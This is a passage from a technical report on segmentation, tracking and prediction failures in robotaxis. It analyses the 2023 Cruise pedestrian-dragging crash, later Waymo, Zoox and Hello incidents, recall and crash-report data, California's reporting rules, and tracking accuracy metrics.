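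| −0.78 | Lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | Lying in the lane | Classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | Lying in the lane | Starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Under the car | Stops |
| 1.83 | Under the car | Starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | Under the car | Stops for good |

### How the tracker could lose her

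The car detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan well until the Nissan hit her. 4.8 seconds before contact, it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the car's own planned path, not with each other.

Exponent's published text does not explain why the track failed, but the way trackers work suggests two possible reasons. While the pedestrian was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof, her lidar points were next to the car's, so the segmentation step could have merged the two. The tracker could also have lost her because she no longer looked like someone walking.

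Her motion also changed abruptly. The software had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph (1.2 m/s), and the Nissan then carried her forward at up to 9.7 m/s. At that speed, a constant-velocity prediction would have fallen behind her by nearly a metre every tenth of a second. A tracker with Autoware's matching limit of 2 to 5 metres would have rejected the next correct detection as too far away if it had missed her for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, depending on the limit.

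### Braking for occupied space

The car braked even though it was not tracking the pedestrian properly. According to Exponent, the software detected an unknown object that it could not track accurately, and it also registered "occupied space" in front of the car. That was enough to trigger braking and steering, which did not require identifying what occupied the space or where it had come from.

Autoware's bare obstacle points serve as a similar backup. In San Francisco, braking for occupied space probably prevented a worse first impact, since the car was still speeding up until the backup took effect. But occupied space, like Autoware's points, has no velocity estimate, so the car could brake for it only once it was in the way. If the car had tracked the pedestrian as she flew towards its lane, it could have braked before she reached it. The brake command instead came half a second after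 she landed, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian, which was when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car could have avoided her by responding at once, but this is true only for a system with no reaction time. A slower response would still have reduced the impact speed. If the software had taken 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes another 0.15 seconds to respond, and the car had then slowed at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 12 mph instead of 18.6 mph.

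The Cruise car had a better opportunity to avoid the collision when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from the point of contact. If it had started braking half a second after the Nissan's impact, a gentle 1.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Exponent writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking deadline, 2.1 seconds after that impact.

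Exponent is more convincing about human drivers. It estimates that they take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and that braking to a stop would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds when only 2.9 were available. In its public summary, Cruise left out Exponent's "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. Koopman argues that accelerating may still have broken California's traffic rules. These require drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to take due care and either slow down or take other safety measures, so a violation is arguable. Either way, the acceleration reduced the car's margin for error. At a steady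 5.5 mph, the car would have been nearly 5 metres farther back when she left its lane. At the speed it later reached, it would take more than half a second to cover that distance, about as long as the software took to start braking after she landed.

### Why the car started moving again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Exponent found that the type of object made no difference here, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The error in San Francisco concerned the pedestrian's position, whereas in Tempe, changes in the pedestrian's classification had repeatedly erased her tracking history.

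The collision detector registered the impact and looked up where nearby tracks had been just beforehand. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars that supplied those tracks. Only one leg was still in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracks therefore did not show her true position, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

A simplified example shows why the leg remained visible. Suppose a lidar is 2 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 1 metre high and 2 metres ahead of it. The lidar can detect a point at height z metres only if the point is at least

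2 × (1 − z) metres

in front of the bonnet. A body 30 cm high would disappear 1.4 metres in front of the car, which is 0.17 seconds before contact at 18.6 mph. A leg raised to 80 cm would remain visible until it was 0.4 metres away. Real cars often have several lidars at different heights, but each has blind areas of its own.

The tracking error then combined with a map error. After a frontal impact, the software would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but it classified this collision as a side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. Exponent calls the side-impact decision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, although by its account correcting either would probably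 have kept the car stationary and prevented the dragging. As Koopman points out, maps will always contain some errors, and a car should be able to avoid driving over someone despite them.

The collision detector could have used the occupied space to correct the mistake. The car had just braked for something directly in front of it and registered an impact a quarter of a second later. If the detector had compared those two facts, it would probably have inferred a frontal collision. But it relied on object tracking, which had already failed.

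### Evidence the software did not combine

The car had several other indications that it had hit a person who was still underneath.

| Evidence | When | How the software responded |
|---|---|---|
| A long track of a pedestrian nearby | Until 2.0 s before contact | Dropped the track |
| Her feet and lower legs in a left-side camera | From contact to the final stop | Detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them |
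| A front wheel running over her | 0.23 s after contact | Activated the anti-lock brakes |
| Her body resisting the car's movement | 3.8 s after contact | Activated traction control |
| The left rear wheel turning differently from the others | 5.8 s after contact | Entered a fault mode and stopped the car |

The car made its final stop because of a misdiagnosis. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024), the software attributed the wheel-speed mismatch to a failed sensor, but the wheel was on the pedestrian's leg. Without that misdiagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

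Each of these signals can have a harmless cause. Wheels can slip on wet paint, and legs beside a car may belong to a bystander. Together they were strong evidence, but the software handled them in separate subsystems.

Even the absence of a detection was informative. Suppose that after the impact there was an even chance that the pedestrian was under the car, and that the sensors would have missed her 10% of the time if she had been anywhere else nearby. Once they detected nobody around the car, the chance that she was underneath would rise to

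0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

An object that vanishes at the edge of a blind area has most likely entered it. A tracker that deletes an object after too many missed detections cannot infer this, because it counts every miss as evidence against the object's existence. It would also need data on which areas the sensors cannot reach.

Koopman describes the car as acting as if it had "forgotten" the pedestrian, and calls this inappropriate when another vehicle has just hit someone a few feet away. In Cruise's internal discussions, staff had called it unrealistic to expect the software to track her through such an impact. Precise tracking would probably have been difficult, but to stay where it was, the car only needed to keep a record that a pedestrian had been there and had not been seen leaving.

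Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman doesn't dispute this, but takes it as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", designs that work as intended but are inadequate for the situation. The two agree on much of the substance. Exponent's list of contributing factors includes the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane, and Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

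The sources disagree on the pedestrian's position when the Cruise car hit her. Exponent concluded from the video that she had been face down on the road for more than half a second before contact. Koopman says she was at least partly on the car's bonnet, based on notes from an interview with a remote operator who had watched delayed video. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that operator. Exponent's frame-by-frame reconstruction is the better evidence, and it is consistent with the lidar's failure to detect most of her body.

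### The decision to move after 0.05 seconds

The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until there is no ambiguity about the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

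A robotaxi that waits in place can block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the decision to automate the pullover. But a wait of a minute or two rarely does as much harm as dragging someone. The software already distinguished collisions with vehicles from other collisions, so the car could apply the waiting rule only to the latter.

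### The recall and the end of Cruise

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles under NHTSA's number 23E-086. Cruise said the defect could make a car wrongly pull over after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. It updated the collision detector and reported that, with the new version, the car in the October crash would have stayed where it was. The recall text doesn't mention any change to how the car tracked pedestrians before an impact.

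Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such collision every two and a half months to two years. Soon after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians close to or under the car. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, chief executive Kyle Vogt and another executive decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

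California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Vogt resigned, other leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. It later closed its robotaxi business. Koopman attributes the shutdown mainly to Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and less to the crash itself.

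NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer in use on public roads. It therefore never ruled on whether the software should have kept track of the pedestrian before impact.

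### Who could see what the car had recorded

The first videos of the crash ended before the car pulled over. A 45-second recording from nine cameras showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise tried to play it for regulators the next day, but connection problems interrupted some of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it learned of the pullover from another agency.

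Even the full video could not show why the car moved. The reasons were in the car's logs, which recorded the track positions, the side-impact decision and the map label. The public knows what the logs contain only through Exponent, which Cruise hired, and through a text that Cruise redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Cruise's early statements about perception show why access to the logs matters. The Autopian reports that one answer Cruise prepared for expected questions was that the car had "detected the pedestrian at all times". Exponent later found that tracking and classification of the pedestrian had become intermittent before the impact, and that afterwards the software detected only her legs, and only briefly.

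### Later incidents beside and under robotaxis

A similar weakness appeared in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary, unoccupied Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to the software, which at speeds below 0.5 m/s might not detect a person lying at certain places right next to the vehicle, so the vehicle could drive off without continuing to detect them.

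Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. According to a company statement quoted in heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the update was meant to improve tracking and prevent the vehicle from moving when a vulnerable person was nearby. It covers more than Cruise's remedy did because it addresses both the lost track and the decision to move. Zoox gave a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff as one reason the problem would not arise at higher speeds. The recall report doesn't state whether that system registered the scooter's impact.

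In the next widely reported case, on 27 October 2025, a shop cat called Kit Kat walked under a Waymo car that had stopped in San Francisco to pick up passengers. A woman crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out. When she stepped back, the car pulled away and a rear wheel hit him. Waymo first said the cat had "darted" under the car as it was leaving, but Mission Local (2025) reported that security video showed him underneath for about 25 seconds.

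A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the company's cars have no sensors on the underside, and pointed out that human drivers can't see the road beneath their cars either. But a human driver might have wondered why a woman was kneeling to look under the car. The software seems to have treated her only as an obstacle, since Waymo says the car left once she was out of its path.

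Every tracker keeps objects in memory for a while, so the robotics professor Missy Cummings overstated the problem when she told Mission Local that automated vehicles lack "object permanence" because they have no memory. The difficulty is deciding how long to keep objects in memory and where to assume they are. With Autoware's one-second limit, a tracker would have deleted the cat long before the car left. Prediction alone would have placed a cat last seen walking at 0.5 m/s about 12 metres away after 25 seconds. A better rule for blind areas is to assume that whatever went in is still there until a sensor detects it coming out. This would sometimes strand a car after an animal had left unseen, and remote staff couldn't check without a camera under the car. Changing Lanes' newsletter article *The Death of KitKat*, which also draws the comparison with Cruise, says that neither Waymo nor Zoox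 is known to have announced such sensors since the 2023 crash.

Investigators have not established whether Waymo's software ever tracked the cat. The company declined to release its video. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had filed no report on the death with the DMV, so a count based on those reports would miss the incident.

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi operated by the bike-sharing company Hello hit two people near a crossing in Zhuzhou, China, and trapped one of them underneath. Bystanders and police lifted the car to free that person, according to Zhou and Lin's *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. The AI Incident Database reports that the authorities suspended the service and the police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle. The police had not issued a finding on fault when Zhou and Lin wrote, so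 it would be premature to compare the car's perception with Cruise's.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The Cruise car in San Francisco had started to pull over on its own after 0.05 seconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Santa Monica collision.

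## How often these errors are to blame: recalls, crash reports and disengagements

For most of the crashes described so far, investigators or the companies published at least part of what the software had recorded. Estimating how often segmentation and tracking errors cause harm requires records that cover many incidents. The United States has had three kinds: recall reports, crash reports under a federal order, and the disengagement reports that California collected until 2026. Companies write all of them and don't have to include the list of objects the software was tracking. The reports show that these errors recur, but they aren't detailed enough to calculate a rate.

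| Record | What triggers it | What it contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall report | A safety defect | The faulty behaviour, the events that led to the recall, the remedy | The technical cause, and how often the fault occurred harmlessly |
| Federal crash report | A crash with the ADS in use or only just switched off | Place, speed, weather, vehicle movements, damage, injuries, a short narrative | What the software detected, tracked and predicted |
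| California disengagement report | A system failure or a driver's takeover during testing | When and why automated driving ended, and the miles driven | What would have happened without the takeover |

### Sixteen recalls by stated fault

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox recalled their driving software at least sixteen times between 2023 and 2026. The table groups these recalls by the fault that the company or NHTSA described.

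| Stated fault | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Wrong position or motion for a road user, or a lost track | Cruise 2023 (articulated bus); Cruise 2023 (pulling over after a collision); Waymo 2024 (towed pickup); Zoox April 2025 (slowly crossing car); Zoox May 2025 (person lying beside the vehicle) |
| Wrong estimate of another vehicle's intentions | Waymo 2025 (school buses) |
| Hazard detected but misjudged | Waymo 2024 (pole); Waymo May 2026 (flooded road) |
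| Unclear whether detection or response failed | Cruise 2024 and Zoox March 2025 (both hard braking); Waymo 2025 (gates and chains); Zoox December 2025 (crossing lane lines); Waymo June 2026 (freeway construction); Zoox July 2026 (smoke); Waymo November 2026 (closed freeway lanes); Waymo November 2026 (police hand signals) |

Five of the sixteen, or 31%, concern where a road user was or how it would move. If all the unclear cases were also errors of this kind, the count would be thirteen, or 81%. Even 31% is a generous estimate for tracking errors, because the software lost track of an object in only two of the five cases, the Cruise pullover and the Zoox recall of May 2025. The other three are prediction errors, and the tracking may have worked correctly. None of the descriptions mentions a split, a merge or an identity switch.

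Zoox's April 2025 recall shows how a prediction can fail even if the tracking is correct. On 8 April, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA, the fault could arise when another vehicle slowly approached at a right angle and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox wrote that at over 40 mph its vehicle might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other would do. The word "confident" suggests that the software settled on one prediction too early, since a car's past motion as it creeps up to a road can't show whether it will stop or pull out.

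The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how often a fault occurs. Waymo's pole recall followed one collision and its gates recall followed sixteen, but each counts as one recall. The number of vehicles recalled is no better a measure, since it is usually the size of the fleet that ran the software.

### Hazards the software detected but misjudged

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo gives four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

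- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for harmless objects like plastic bags. After the Tempe crash, Kevin Driscoll argued that a car mainly needs to know whether something is safe to hit, and the pole recall shows that this judgement can also be wrong. Segmentation and tracking may have worked perfectly here, because a pole doesn't move and the software must have picked it out as an object in order to score it.

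Waymo corrected both the software and the map. Each correction by itself would have removed one of the four conditions, so the pole collision, like the Cruise dragging, had more than one necessary cause.

The flood recall is an even clearer case of a correct detection followed by a poor decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because Waymo had not described a final remedy.

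Waymo's school bus recall is harder to classify. Its cars stopped for buses with flashing lights and then set off again too soon. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the ADS sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it to clear the road. The company linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, but no collisions.

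The cars had detected the buses and were already stopping for them, but a change to prediction caused the fault. The form's cause field is blank, and the explanation appears under the description of the defect. Anyone who sorted recalls by the cause field alone would miss one of the most informative explanations Waymo has filed.

### Recalls too vague to sort

Waymo blamed its collisions with gates and chains on how its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That wording, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers almost any fault between the sensors and the brakes. A chain could defeat the software in several ways:

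- The lidar may miss it. If the laser beams are 0.2° apart vertically, the gaps between them are about 7 cm wide at 20 metres, and a taut chain 2 cm thick can lie between two beams.
- The few points that do come back may be too sparse to form an object, or the software may group them with the gateposts and leave the middle apparently open.
- The software may detect the chain but give it a low damage score, as it did with the pole.

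Only the second would be a segmentation error. Waymo could presumably tell them apart from its logs. The sixteen collisions may well have had different causes, which would explain the "or". The recall covers 1,212 vehicles, and nobody was hurt in the collisions.

The filing on freeway construction has the same problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars could drive at speed into construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. According to the report's chronology, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognised in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed off the next lane. The Phoenix events therefore look like recognition failures, but the Bay Area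 events could have had either cause.

Both groups can be explained without a tracking error. A tracker could follow every cone correctly while the rest of the software failed to recognize that a row of cones closes a lane.

Waymo updated its software in June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways. Days later Waymo issued the two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. For now, the remedy for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways. The new incidents suggest that the June update did not cover the full range of closures, though Waymo's cars may also have been driving more freeway miles by then.

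The other November recall involves cars that, according to Rivers, "failed to stay stopped" for police hand signals. The public descriptions are consistent with a car losing track of the officer, misreading a gesture or following a traffic light instead.

Smoke poses a different difficulty because it has no fixed boundary. A dense plume can return laser pulses as if it were solid and hide whatever is behind it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a Las Vegas fire scene that nobody had yet cordoned off, then braked hard and tried to steer away, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox attributed this to software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company said its update would improve the software's existing ability to do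 both, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The late braking suggests that the vehicle eventually reacted to something, but doesn't show whether that was the smoke or an object inside it.

Hard braking is the category most likely to include unrecognized phantom objects, but at least one of the Zoox cases involved a real object. In April 2024, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind after it braked "unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist", according to a chronology published by NHTSA. The software had detected the cyclist, but it may have judged them to be closer than they were, misjudged their sideways speed or simply reacted too strongly.

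### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one, and they no longer have to report minor ones that cause less than about $1,000 of damage. A drop in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new rule instead of better driving.

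The form describes the crash rather than the software. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) started with 2,703 reports that had 137 data fields each. The fields it describes include lighting, road surface, speed limit, the movement of each vehicle and the areas of damage. None of them records whether the ADS had detected the other party, for how long, or as what. Researchers can use such data to find when and where crashes cluster, but not to tell whether the ADS lost track of an object.

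The narrative in one Waymo report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes how a car in Chandler, Arizona, drove through a gate opening in June 2025 and scraped its underside on the raised gate track. It includes the time, the direction of travel and the part of the car that touched the track. It doesn't mention whether the software had detected the track, which is the fact needed to connect the crash to the previous month's recall involving gates.

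Companies also choose what to emphasise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the federal files into 2,450 separate incidents and used a language model to classify each narrative. Damage data showed that the ADS vehicle had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model, which read only the narratives, identified just 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Narratives also leave out plain facts that the same company entered elsewhere on the form. At least 18% of narratives about crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag, and 46% of those about crashes where the company had named a police agency didn't mention the police. Given these omissions, companies can't be expected to volunteer details such as a misassigned lidar point.

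The federal data doesn't include near misses, so they are known only if they become public in some other way. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo in May 2024, it listed 22 incidents. Seventeen were crashes reported under the order. The other five were not crashes and came from public sources. If a merge error makes a car pass too close to a pedestrian, but the pedestrian jumps out of the way, the federal data won't include the incident.

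### Disengagement reports

Disengagement reports should in principle fill this gap, because test drivers take over before a crash. Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report and explain each time the technology failed or a driver needed to take control for safety.

The best-known early analysis is *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018) by Banerjee and colleagues. It covers 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents reported for 144 vehicles, which drove 1,116,605 miles between 2014 and 2017. They sorted the causes by analysing the text of the reports, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning in either perception or decision and control. They also found that the automated vehicles had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. Those vehicles were prototypes, and current robotaxis have a very different record.

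The 64% figure is often the only large number available on this subject, but it doesn't measure the rate of tracking errors because it depends on what companies chose to write in their reports, which was very little. Waymo's early reports used standard entries such as "disengage for a perception discrepancy" and "disengage for incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants".

Suppose the software merges a pedestrian with a parked car, and the test driver brakes. The company could file this as a perception discrepancy, the same label it could use for a lorry split in two or a cyclist detected a second late. If the merge gave the parked car a false speed, the error would show up as a wrong prediction, and the company might file it under prediction instead. The driver saw only that the test car wasn't slowing down, so telling these cases apart requires the sensor data and the tracks,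 which companies did not have to submit.

Drivers also differ in how readily they take over. Two companies might run identical software that makes ten serious perception errors in every 1,000 miles. If one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, they might do so for eight of the ten errors, and the company would report a disengagement every 125 miles. If the other tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car recovers, they might take over only twice, and it would report one every 500 miles. The second company's disengagement rate would be four times lower, though it is probably running the greater risk.

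Some disengagements have nothing to do with perception, but it can take an investigation to establish that. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the shutdown was caused by a tiny rounding difference that a diagnostic check could wrongly flag as an error in the vehicle's location.

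Later studies have used larger or richer data but still don't establish causes. Palit and colleagues review several that used California's crash reports. A 2020 study of 114 crashes found that crashes during driver-initiated takeovers were a recurring theme. A 2023 study of 260 crashes found that drivers disengaged more often shortly before a collision when a transit vehicle was involved. These studies identify the circumstances of a takeover but not what the software got wrong.

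For *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 social media videos and kept 2,119 filmed from cars with driver assistance. In 477 of them, the system made an error and the driver took over without a crash or near miss. Video shows the timing of an event far better than a one-line report does, and it captures events that no company had to report. But the 477 cases still combine perception and decision errors, because the videos show the road but not the software's object list. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since people upload clips they find striking and nobody knows how many miles were driven without incident.

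### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that end disengagement reporting. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had argued for the change. The new reporting duties took effect 120 days after the rules did, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of adoption.

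Companies must now report monthly on system failures in which a test driver took over, meaning malfunctions that stop the ADS from reliably performing its driving task "on a sustained basis". Each company decides which malfunctions meet this definition. The rule excludes many of the takeovers that drivers make only out of caution, but it may also exclude many segmentation and tracking errors. If the system merges two objects for half a second and then separates them again, that is hardly a sustained malfunction, even if the driver had to brake to avoid hitting someone.

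The cause categories are no more specific than before. They include software issues, hardware issues, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. But companies must add a description that a non-technical reader can understand, so the new reports could be more informative than the old ones if the DMV insists on detail.

Reports of hard braking are the more promising addition. A test vehicle's braking counts if it exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state the type of object the ADS perceived ("no recognized object" is an option), how far away it was, and how fast the gap was closing.

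These figures could give the public its first regular evidence of late detection. If a vehicle starts braking 12 metres from a stationary car while approaching it at 15 m/s, it is 0.8 seconds from impact at that speed, and something has gone wrong. The same figures would be unremarkable for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Phantom objects will be harder to identify, because software that brakes for a phantom has usually classified it as a real object. If the phantom was labelled "vehicle", the company could truthfully report that the ADS had perceived another vehicle.

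The braking rule excludes slower city streets, where robotaxis meet most pedestrians, and applies only to vehicles under a testing permit. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving between 2023 and September 2025 at 61.5 million miles, compared with about 9 million test miles by all permit holders in the year to November 2025. Most driving by Waymo, the largest operator, therefore falls outside the rule, as it did with disengagement reporting, which didn't cover commercial service.

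The California DMV gets the most useful evidence only if it asks for it. After a collision or a system failure, it may request sensor data from the previous 30 seconds, including "camera footage with target tracking representations", which could show a split or a merge directly. Companies must store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision for three years. In the Cruise crash, those 30 seconds would have included the moment when the software lost the pedestrian, but not its later decision to pull over. The reporting rules don't require the DMV to publish the data it obtains.

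### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo, the largest robotaxi fleet, has a good overall crash record, whatever these errors contribute to it. Teoh and colleagues (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that its driverless cars were involved in police-reportable crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Jang. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The general result is hard to dismiss because an insurers' institute and the company agree on it, but it applies only to Waymo, since few other operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

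Jang avoids the need for mileage by asking what kinds of crash occur, given that there was one. This brings in every operator, although Waymo still dominates the data. Some of the results bear indirectly on tracking:

- In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit someone else about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them. The human ratio is 100 to 100.
- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share as they do among human drivers.

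If the software often lost track of the vehicle ahead, driverless cars would rear-end other vehicles more often. Frequent velocity errors would tend to cause more crashes during turns across traffic, which require a good estimate of an oncoming car's speed. Both results suggest that the software tracks ordinary vehicles in ordinary traffic reliably enough to avoid most collisions.

These results don't measure perception alone, though. Needless braking would cause more people to hit the robotaxi from behind, which would lower the first ratio without any improvement in tracking. But the effect would have to be huge to explain the gap. Even if needless braking had doubled the number of times that others hit the robotaxi, the corrected ratio would be only 24 to 100. The second result is more doubtful, because it depends partly on how the language model classified the narratives, and because a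 cautious planner or a route that avoids difficult turns would also produce it.

Comparisons of injuries also need to be corrected for empty vehicles. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data had nobody inside to be injured. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury.

Crash rates also barely reflect the rare failures described in earlier sections. Suppose tracking errors cause one in twenty of Waymo's remaining crashes. If a bad software release doubled those errors, total crashes would rise by 5%, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 68% to about 66%. Ordinary statistical variation could hide a change of that size for months. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average even if a particular fault, such as mispredicting the motion of a towed pickup, causes one car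 after another to hit the same vehicle.

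## Measuring tracking errors and their effect on driving

Researchers can measure the rate of tracking errors from labelled recordings, but not from crash reports or recalls. For datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, people drew a box around each object in each frame and gave every object an identity number. Researchers run a tracker on the recordings and compare its output with these labels. They can do this only after the event, so live monitoring needs other methods. The result is usually a single score, and a tracker with a better score will not necessarily cause fewer collisions.

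### Three scores for the same track

MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) adds up three kinds of error and divides by the number of true objects, counting each object once per frame:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false objects + identity switches) ÷ true objects

MOTA counts an identity switch whenever an object's track number differs from its previous one, so a track that breaks and restarts counts too.

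IDF1 measures how consistently a tracker keeps identities. As *MOTChallenge* (2020) explains, the calculation first pairs each true object with at most one track for the whole recording. Then

IDF1 = 2·IDTP ÷ (2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP is the number of boxes on which the paired object and track match. IDFN and IDFP are the numbers of unmatched true boxes and unmatched tracked boxes, respectively.

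Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argue that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to association. Their own score, higher order tracking accuracy, is the geometric mean of the two:

HOTA = √(DetA · AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false objects. AssA is the average of a score given to each correct detection. That score is the number of frames in which the detection's true object and its track match, divided by that number plus the remaining boxes of both. The published score also averages over 19 overlap thresholds, from 5% to 95%, so it rewards accurate boxes as well.

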